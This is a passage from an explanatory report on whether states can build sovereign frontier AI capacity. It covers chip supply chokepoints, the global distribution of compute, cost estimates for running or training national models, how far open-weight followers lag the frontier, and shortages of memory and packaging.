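# Can states build their own frontier AI capacity, and can anyone monopolise what it needs?

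## What a frontier AI facility is made of and who has one

A frontier AI facility is a data centre, or a group of neighbouring ones, with enough specialised chips to train or run frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Engineers call the computing power behind these models compute and measure it by the number and speed of the chips. The largest facilities draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost tens of billions of dollars, and most of them are in the United States. One Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all their chips, and it relies on a few memory makers and on a single Dutch supplier for its most advanced machines.

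This concentration worries governments elsewhere. A country with no such facility has to rent capacity or buy finished AI services from foreign firms, which answer to foreign law. Many governments have started to build AI capacity, but they disagree widely about how much of it has to be their own.

### From a chip design to the power grid

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the full AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, chip design and data centre capacity. The route of a single chip is easier to follow.

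An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of many multiplications and additions done in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Making a chip starts with its designers, who set its requirements, describe its circuits in an abstract model and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. This design work takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The designers work from the start with a kit of technical data for one factory's manufacturing process, supplied by that factory, so they cannot simply take a finished layout to another manufacturer.

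The factory, or fab, then prints the layout on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and print a pattern on it by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, a step called lithography. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. The machines then wash off the coating and repeat the process with the next pattern. Over hundreds of steps, this builds up the transistors and then the metal wiring that joins them. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use a shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print finer features. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Among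 the large designers, only Huawei now gets its AI chips, called Ascend, from a separate manufacturing chain, because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data if it relied on ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it. HBM is the most expensive component of a finished AI chip, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

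A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins processor and memory into one device. After fabrication, a plant cuts the wafer into individual chips and tests them. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the main example of advanced packaging, the processors that pass then go onto a connecting layer of silicon with their memory stacks. Production needs all of these parts in the right proportion. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two AI chips can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and leading-edge silicon, so a count of finished chips does not show which part is scarce.

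The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack, a metal cabinet a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release it to the air. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the site also has diesel generators for emergencies and gets its main power supply from the public grid, gas turbines on the premises, or both.

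Electricity supply limits where these facilities can be built. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. A single very large site needs about 3 gigawatts, so France or Britain could host a few, but neither could match the American total without a much larger power system.

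For anyone who wants to stop a rival from building, the obvious place to look is the step in this sequence with the fewest suppliers. An input is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. ASML's EUV machines are the textbook candidate.

### Training a model, running it, and two kinds of input

Training a model means using a vast body of data to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers improve. A frontier developer does this with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together for weeks or longer. Running the trained model, called inference, takes far less computing per request than training, but the total grows with the number of users and tasks.

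Researchers add up different kinds of chips using the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's seventh-generation TPU, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it uses the manufacturer's top speed and ignores how well a chip performs on a particular job.

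xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates what a challenger would need, because the final training run is only a part of the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over that year, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to running models for its users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, including those that led nowhere, and only the remainder to final training runs. The bill also keeps rising: the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

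A country can skip training if someone else publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. It then needs only the capacity to run the model, though it depends on the publisher for the next version.

The things a facility consumes also fall into two groups. Building inputs are needed to create or enlarge capacity, and include chips, chipmaking machines and the transformers that connect a site to the grid. Running inputs, such as electricity, fuel, cooling, spare parts and software support, are needed continuously to keep existing capacity working. If a supplier withholds chips, the installed ones keep working, but the country falls behind as others add more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A country that held 3% of it at the start of such a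 year, and received nothing new, would finish with about 1%. If a supplier withholds electricity, the facility stops as soon as its emergency generators run out of fuel. Some goods belong to both groups, such as chips, which can replace failed ones or add capacity.

### What "sovereign AI" means

Governments usually call this sovereign AI, a phrase that Nvidia, which sells the chips, did the most to spread. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He repeated the message in Dubai, and in February 2024 Nvidia launched a range of products under that name. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and cites reports that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14%, of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's interest as a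 seller explains why the phrase so often means buying a data centre full of its hardware, though it doesn't make the idea wrong. Such a purchase puts the machines on national soil but leaves the buyer dependent on Nvidia.

Definitions of AI sovereignty vary. The World Economic Forum defines it as relying less on foreign AI, through domestic capabilities and assured access to data, technology, expertise and infrastructure. IBM defines it as a nation's or organisation's ability to control all of its AI technology, from the computers up to the models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes both and proposes the term "partial sovereignty" instead. It means that a country has more or less control at each layer (energy, chips, data centres, models, applications) and need not choose between owning everything and owning nothing. In India, for example,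 firms and public bodies train models for Indian languages, while American companies supply most of the processors and much of the cloud capacity those models depend on.

CSET also distinguishes between a state's possible motives, which are security and economic growth, freedom from foreign technology, and influence abroad through its own standards and culture. These can conflict. A government that cares most about growth may do better with the best foreign model today than with a weaker domestic one in three years, and CSET accepts that rapid adoption can outweigh sovereignty for countries behind the frontier.

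Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the same idea into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning how far AI systems reflect local languages and values. The sovereignty index is the weighted average

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N.

Each score rises with spending, with diminishing returns. The compute score is C = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The models score also gets a bonus proportional to D × C, so neither chips nor data adds much control over models without the other. With a fixed budget, the best plan is to divide spending so that an extra dollar would raise the index equally in any of the four areas. Openness to foreign technology enters as a separate term, a benefit that levels off minus a penalty for exposure that rises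 linearly.

The formula is best read as a statement of the trade-off, because the weights are a government's own priorities and Singh and Sengupta offer no measured values for the other parameters. Its linear cost is doubtful here, since losing the only supplier of an input can halt everything, while losing one of five is a nuisance. Singh and Sengupta also allow for a cost that rises more steeply, which is surely the right choice for any input with a single source.

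Meinhardt and colleagues take a view close to CSET's. They define sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI within a range of interdependent arrangements, and they call complete self-sufficiency practically impossible. They may be right, but that judgement depends largely on the word "complete". A state that falls well short of making every part itself might still train a frontier model, or keep one running through a long dispute with its suppliers.

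### Why a state might want the capacity at home

For most of the computer age, governments could leave data centres to the market. The case for treating them differently is that, if AI comes to do much of a country's work, the amount of work the country can get done will depend on how much AI it can run. Software, research, administration, medical advice and the direction of automated factories would all draw on the same stock of chips and power, so a shortage of compute would slow almost everything at once, as a shortage of electricity would. The term "abundance infrastructure" covers what a country would use to make AI-produced goods and services plentiful: the data centres, their power and chip supply, and any automated production they direct.

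Singh and Sengupta also compare AI to electricity, but draw a different lesson. They note that early power grids were usually under state control, then grew into regional and international networks because larger systems were cheaper and easier to balance. AI may develop the same way, and it is easier to deliver over long distances than electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds. A model may need ten seconds to write a long answer, so for most purposes users can't tell where the computer is.

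Speed of service is therefore a weak reason to build at home, and security of supply is a stronger one. A country that buys AI from abroad gets the same answers as everyone else until the seller raises the price, serves domestic customers first during a shortage, or is ordered by its government to stop. How much a state should pay to insure against these risks depends on how much of the work AI has taken over and how likely a cut-off is.

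### Where the compute is now

Three different facts hide behind the statement that a country "has" compute: where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them.

The best current estimate of where AI compute is located comes from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so researchers can trace them from there and add the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is still growing. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. The same article puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, which is higher than its share of compute because many of its chips are weaker models.

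Other counts differ somewhat. CSET gives the United States 75% and China 15%. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up the capacity of known AI clusters in each region. In July 2025, American clusters had 1,401 of the 2,042 quintillion operations per second counted, or 69%, and Chinese clusters had 359, or 18%. The sample covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve's staff treat the Chinese figure as a minimum.

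Smuggling makes China's total compute more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country up to the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be a third of China's total of about 2 million. At the top of the range, China's total would be 2.9 million, still under 15% of the roughly 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those chips were about as efficient as OpenAI's, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. On any of these figures, the United States has at least about four times as much compute as China.

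Ownership is even more concentrated, with a handful of companies holding most of the compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest cloud and data centre firms, are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the American share of 72% only by coincidence, because hyperscalers keep some of their chips abroad and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

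OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, rent nearly all of their hardware. Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five frontier developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were probably running worldwide by then, so the five developers' share was about 38%. This assumes that new chips took three months to install. If they took six, only 12 million were running, and the share was about half. The rest of the world's AI compute ran other companies' models and handled tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

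A government has legal power over the building and electricity supply of a data centre on its soil, but a foreign company may own the chips and another may have rented them for years ahead. Liu and Turobov find similar splits along the whole supply chain. Swiss companies take part in nine elements, but only one of those activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts activity in four elements and has a domestic company in one. They add that neither hosting an activity nor having a domestic company involved establishes government control.

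The five largest of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all American. Epoch AI tracks the sites using satellite images and permits, and estimates that together they hold between 30% and 79% of the world's working AI compute.

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
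| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. It has 5.5% of the compute of Colossus 2 but uses 14% as much electricity, or about two and a half times as much per unit of compute. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a country that took two years to build an equal of today's Colossus 2 would end up with a site about a tenth the size of the largest one at that time.

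### The two questions

A government outside the United States therefore faces two questions. Can it assemble the chips, electricity, sites and skilled people to train and run models close to the best available before the frontier moves out of reach? And can any one firm or state control a building input or a running input tightly enough to stop others from building such facilities or keeping them running? A firm or state has that much control if it can withhold the input for longer than the buyer can manage without it or would need to find a substitute.

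## Choosing a target and working out its cost

How much a state has to build depends on what it wants the capacity for. It could run open-weight models in its own data centres and train nothing. It could train a national model that only has to be good enough for schools, courts and offices. It could try to match frontier models some months after their release. Or it could train and serve frontier models in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The smallest useful version of the cheapest option costs under $2 million, and the most expensive option costs well over $200 billion.

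| Target | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost to install | Technical staff | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight models | 32 for one copy of a large model; 25,000 for 10 million regular users | 30 kilowatts to 25 megawatts | $1.6 million to $1.3 billion | 5 to 100 | A good model under its own law, but no say in the next version |
| Train a national model | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 to 2 megawatts | $50 million to $100 million | 50 to 200 | A weaker model that suits local needs, and people who know how to train one |
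| Match the frontier some months late | 100,000 to 300,000 | 100 to 300 megawatts | $5 billion to $15 billion | Several hundred | Most of the frontier's ability, and the means to improve on it alone |
| Train and serve at the frontier | 6 to 7 million | 5 to 6 gigawatts | $250 billion to $300 billion | Thousands | The best models as soon as they exist, and control over who uses them |

These figures are orders of magnitude for late 2026. The staff numbers are the least certain, since they are judgements rather than counts. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 contributors in its report on V3, a strong open-weight model released in December 2024.

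### The price of compute

Most of the arithmetic needs only two prices, and the first is the rent for a chip. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, a year in which its stock of chips grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it had about a million on average, each cost $16,000 for the year, or a little under $2 an hour.

The other is the price of building. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank described Stargate, their joint construction programme, as 10 gigawatts for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. That is a round number from a plan, not an audited cost, but OpenAI's rent is consistent with it. In 2025 OpenAI rented about 1.25 gigawatts on average, at roughly $13 billion per gigawatt a year. Four years at that rate come to $52 billion per gigawatt.

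A gigawatt of recent equipment provides about a million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet averaged 0.9 million per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and the newer Colossus 2 provides 1.2 million. A thousand H100-equivalents therefore need about a megawatt. They cost about $50 million to install or $18 million a year to rent.

The length of a training run follows from the number of operations, the number of chips and their speed. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most common in training, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that they achieve is their utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents then takes

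10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. That is 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million to rent.

### Running a model that someone else trained

A state that only wants to use AI can skip all of this. The minimum size of its machine then depends on how much memory the model needs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could just hold the model. Four standard servers, with 32 chips in total, would leave room for the users' conversations. These servers cost about $1.6 million and would serve a ministry.

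Serving a country takes far more. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most large models now use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model of December 2026, has about 55 billion active parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo needs about 1.1 × 10^11 operations per token. If 10 million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, including everything the model reads on their behalf, that makes a trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10^23 operations a day. Chips generating text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reach only 10% of their peak speed, the country needs about 13,000 H100-equivalents on average, and perhaps 25,000 to handle busy hours.

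Renting 25,000 chips costs about $1.2 million a day. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so a trillion tokens a day would cost at least $2 million at list prices. The two models differ and big customers get discounts, but at this volume running a model domestically need not cost more than buying the service.

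Woodward and Rogoyski say that small and middle powers can achieve control over inference, deployment, data and governance, and nothing in the arithmetic casts doubt on this.

A state that relies on open-weight models is still vulnerable, because Moonshot or Amazon may decide not to publish the next version. A model it has already downloaded would keep working but quickly become outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski think that open-weight models are both more capable and more exposed to politics than most people assume.

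### Training a national model

SK Telecom's A.X K1 is a South Korean attempt to do without foreign models. It has 33 billion active parameters and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, on 1,024 to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips, over about 73 days. A common rule puts the operations in a training run at 6 × active parameters × tokens: two for each parameter to process a token, and four more to work out how the parameter should change. For A.X K1 this gives

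6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24,

a fiftieth of a 10^26 run. The chip-hours would cost about $4 million to $5 million to rent.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two middle-income countries, Brazil and Mexico, could afford a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. It compares two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older A100, over 90 and 150 days. The total cost is $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with A100s. The A100 options cost more because the chip is much slower, so a buyer needs over six times as many. Electricity costs at most $0.4 million. All the options fall below the paper's ceiling of $52 million, which is based on a year's investment in a Mexican internet programme.

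The paper's cost assumptions are generous, though. It prices an H100 at $33,000, plus 30% for the rest of the server, and the only other costs it includes are import duty and electricity. Its published totals for the two countries are nearly identical, although Brazil charges a 16% duty on the chips and Mexico charges none. The paper's own formula gives about 350 H100s for the 90-day schedule and 210 for the 150-day one, with total costs ranging from $9 million to $17 million.

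The assumed chip speed matters more. Malagon and colleagues use the H100's peak at a lower precision, 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a utilisation of 55.2%, which gives 1.1 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. SK Telecom's chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s, reached only 2 to 3 × 10^14. At that speed the 90-day run would need 1,260 to 1,890 H100s, cost $54 million to $81 million in Mexico and exceed the ceiling. Over 150 days it would cost $32 million to $49 million. This strengthens one of the study's main points, that a government short of money can train for longer on fewer chips. It also shows that a budget of $8 million is too low. A hundred engineers at $150,000 a year would alone cost $15 million, as much as all the H100s in the study.

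Tens of millions of dollars is still a modest sum for a national project, but deciding whether to spend it is harder when stronger models are free to download. Malagon and colleagues aim for a "strategically sufficient" model, one that is below the frontier but able to support education, legal reasoning, administration and local languages, and open to public audit. A government that cares mostly about the quality of the service would probably do better to adapt an open-weight model. Training from scratch makes more sense if it wants to know exactly what went into the model, or wants a team that could carry on if developers stopped releasing free models.

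### Why the final run is a poor measure of cost

Recent disclosures seem to put training a frontier model within a medium-sized state's budget. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published details of the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At $2 per chip-hour, each of those runs cost less than $140 million.

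Anthropic says it trained most of its Claude models this year with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that figure includes the later stages of training, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the IT之家 report, so a newcomer should expect to need more operations for the same result. Epoch AI notes that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, which other models write, and on distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Both can use a lot of compute that the usual method of counting leaves out.

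Experiments are a much bigger omission. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, about half a million H100-equivalents, for research and training, at a cost of about $8 billion. Running all year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations, enough for 60 training runs of 10^26 operations each. Even if OpenAI's biggest run was several times larger than that, it was a small part of the total.

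A developer can't skip the experiments, because they are how it learns what to put into the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

On these exponents, a state with as many good researchers as a leading lab but a tenth of its research compute would make discoveries at 35% of the lab's pace. If it also had only a tenth of the researchers, its pace would fall to 10% of the lab's. The exponents are rough, but a state needs both chips and researchers, because researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without chips, and someone has to come up with experiments worth running.

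The other half, which serves users, is the half that brings in money.

### Following the frontier and competing at it

A state that wants to stay some months behind the leaders needs its own research programme, though a smaller one than theirs. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents running all year perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is enough for one training run of 10^26, with about twelve times as much left for experiments, smaller models and the later stages of training. The year's computing total is a fifth of what OpenAI had for research in 2025. The chips need about 100 megawatts and cost about $5 billion to install, or $1.8 billion a year to rent, if the state can find enough to buy or rent. Serving the public at home could double or triple the total cost, which explains the upper end of the range in the table.

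A state could avoid the cost of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, by downloading a pretrained open-weight model. It could then spend its whole budget on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan's figures show how much this second stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining. The state would still need experiments, practice tasks and specialists, and it would depend on someone else for the next base model.

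Competing at the frontier means matching companies such as OpenAI, which ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Anthropic, which had 1.4 according to an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company by the end of 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the equipment for each would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. Both companies rent their capacity, so they pay for it over time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

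For an economy a tenth the size of America's, $275 billion would be about 8% of annual output. The leading companies can afford such costs because customers and investors pay them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A state-backed developer without customers abroad would need the treasury to cover the shortfall every year. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that whether open-weight developers keep up depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. Users also supply feedback, which closed labs may be able to train on directly. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states could train at the leaders' pace, and these figures support that conclusion.

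### Can followers always catch up cheaply?

People often argue that a state can wait, because training methods improve so fast that last year's frontier is always cheap to reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models from different years on a common scale and estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of six each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations to train today should take about a sixth of that in a year.

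The longer the state waits, the less compute its final run needs. After t months, the run needs a fraction 6^(−t/12) of the original compute, which is 64% after three months, 41% after six and 17% after twelve.

Meanwhile, the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Suppose that a state matches the frontier once and then keeps its budget constant. If frontier costs grow by a factor g each year and the cost of any fixed level of ability falls by a factor d, the state falls behind by ln g ÷ (ln g + ln d) years every year. With d at 6 and g between 2 and 3.5, that is three to five months. CNAS, a Washington think tank, once projected a slower fall of 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which would make it four to six months. Across both estimates, the state would be ten to seventeen months behind after three years.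 A state can therefore catch up cheaply to a fixed level of ability, but it has to raise its budget every year to stay close to the frontier.

Even this assumes that the follower gets all of the leaders' improvements at once, which is doubtful because labs keep many of their methods secret. Some methods also help much only in large runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A state that trains small models would therefore gain less than a factor of six a year in efficiency.

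*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far actual followers lag. It takes each open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177. These figures depend on the day of measurement, because the lag grows daily until the next release. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

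Amazon is one of the world's richest owners of AI chips, yet its open-weight model was three months further behind than a Chinese start-up's, which was built with much less compute. Amazon may have better models that it doesn't publish, but a state can't assume that paying for a large data centre will produce a correspondingly capable model.

Followers may owe some of their speed to copying the leaders' models. American labs and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, and some critics think open-weight progress would stall without it. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column sympathetic to the Chinese labs, replies that Moonshot improved its model after the Americans had tightened their defences, and that the company attributes the improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture. That counts against the claim that distillation explains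 everything, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed, and Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences were tightened. A state that plans to follow should allow for the leaders making copying harder.

The lag also varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work.

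Difficult tasks can widen the gap further. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release on Raschka's measure. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment from the same month, which tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. On a separate set of 41 tasks against real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers wouldn't have got the same performance. But for a state that wants AI to defend its own networks, the three-month figure understates the gap.

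All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. The gap between a follower and the best model is therefore longer than 93 days, and outsiders can't measure it. The gap may also come to matter more, because a lab can immediately use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. If he is right, a follower that stayed three months behind could still fall further behind in ability.

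## Buying the chips: shortages, queues and export permission

A state that has chosen a target and found the money still needs someone to sell it the chips. Suppliers can't make chips as fast as customers order them, so the state has to queue behind the largest companies in the world. It may also need permission from the US government, even if TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and ships them straight to the buyer.

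### Which parts are scarce

The shortage has moved from one part of the chip to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's packaging, memory and leading-edge silicon goes to the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025 they took nearly all the output of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, and packaging limited how many AI chips anyone could make. TSMC then expanded and the limit eased during 2025, although the four designers still took 80 to 85% of CoWoS output.

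High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the new limit. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, more than twice the H200's 141, so demand for memory grows faster than the number of chips. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese customers had been major buyers until then, and Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. By the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all the world's HBM, and by the end of the year Nvidia's share was over three-quarters. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

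Leading-edge silicon was easier to get than HBM or CoWoS. The four designers used only about 11% of world capacity in 2024 and 2025, because the same factories also make processors for phones and PCs. A designer that needed more could outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS have almost no customers outside AI to outbid, so extra supply has to come from new plants.

By September 2026, chip manufacturing and packaging capacity were both short. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC could not meet demand for its two most advanced manufacturing processes or for CoWoS packaging, and that Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity. Two months earlier, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The shortage had also reached older processes and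 independent packaging firms, and some chip designers had customers but no factory to make their chips (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*). Memory was also short, and Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that 2027 could be worse than 2026 for memory generally (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

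TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity, but the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. That is growth of about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. For both trends to continue, each packaged wafer would have to yield about 1.8 times as much computing power every year. That would be difficult, because new chips get much of their extra speed from larger packages, which use up more of the wafer. The queue will probably last for several years unless demand falls.

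### What the queue means for a small buyer

A state orders finished servers rather than buying memory or packaging separately. How soon the servers arrive depends on how much of each component the chip designer has reserved and which customers it serves first.

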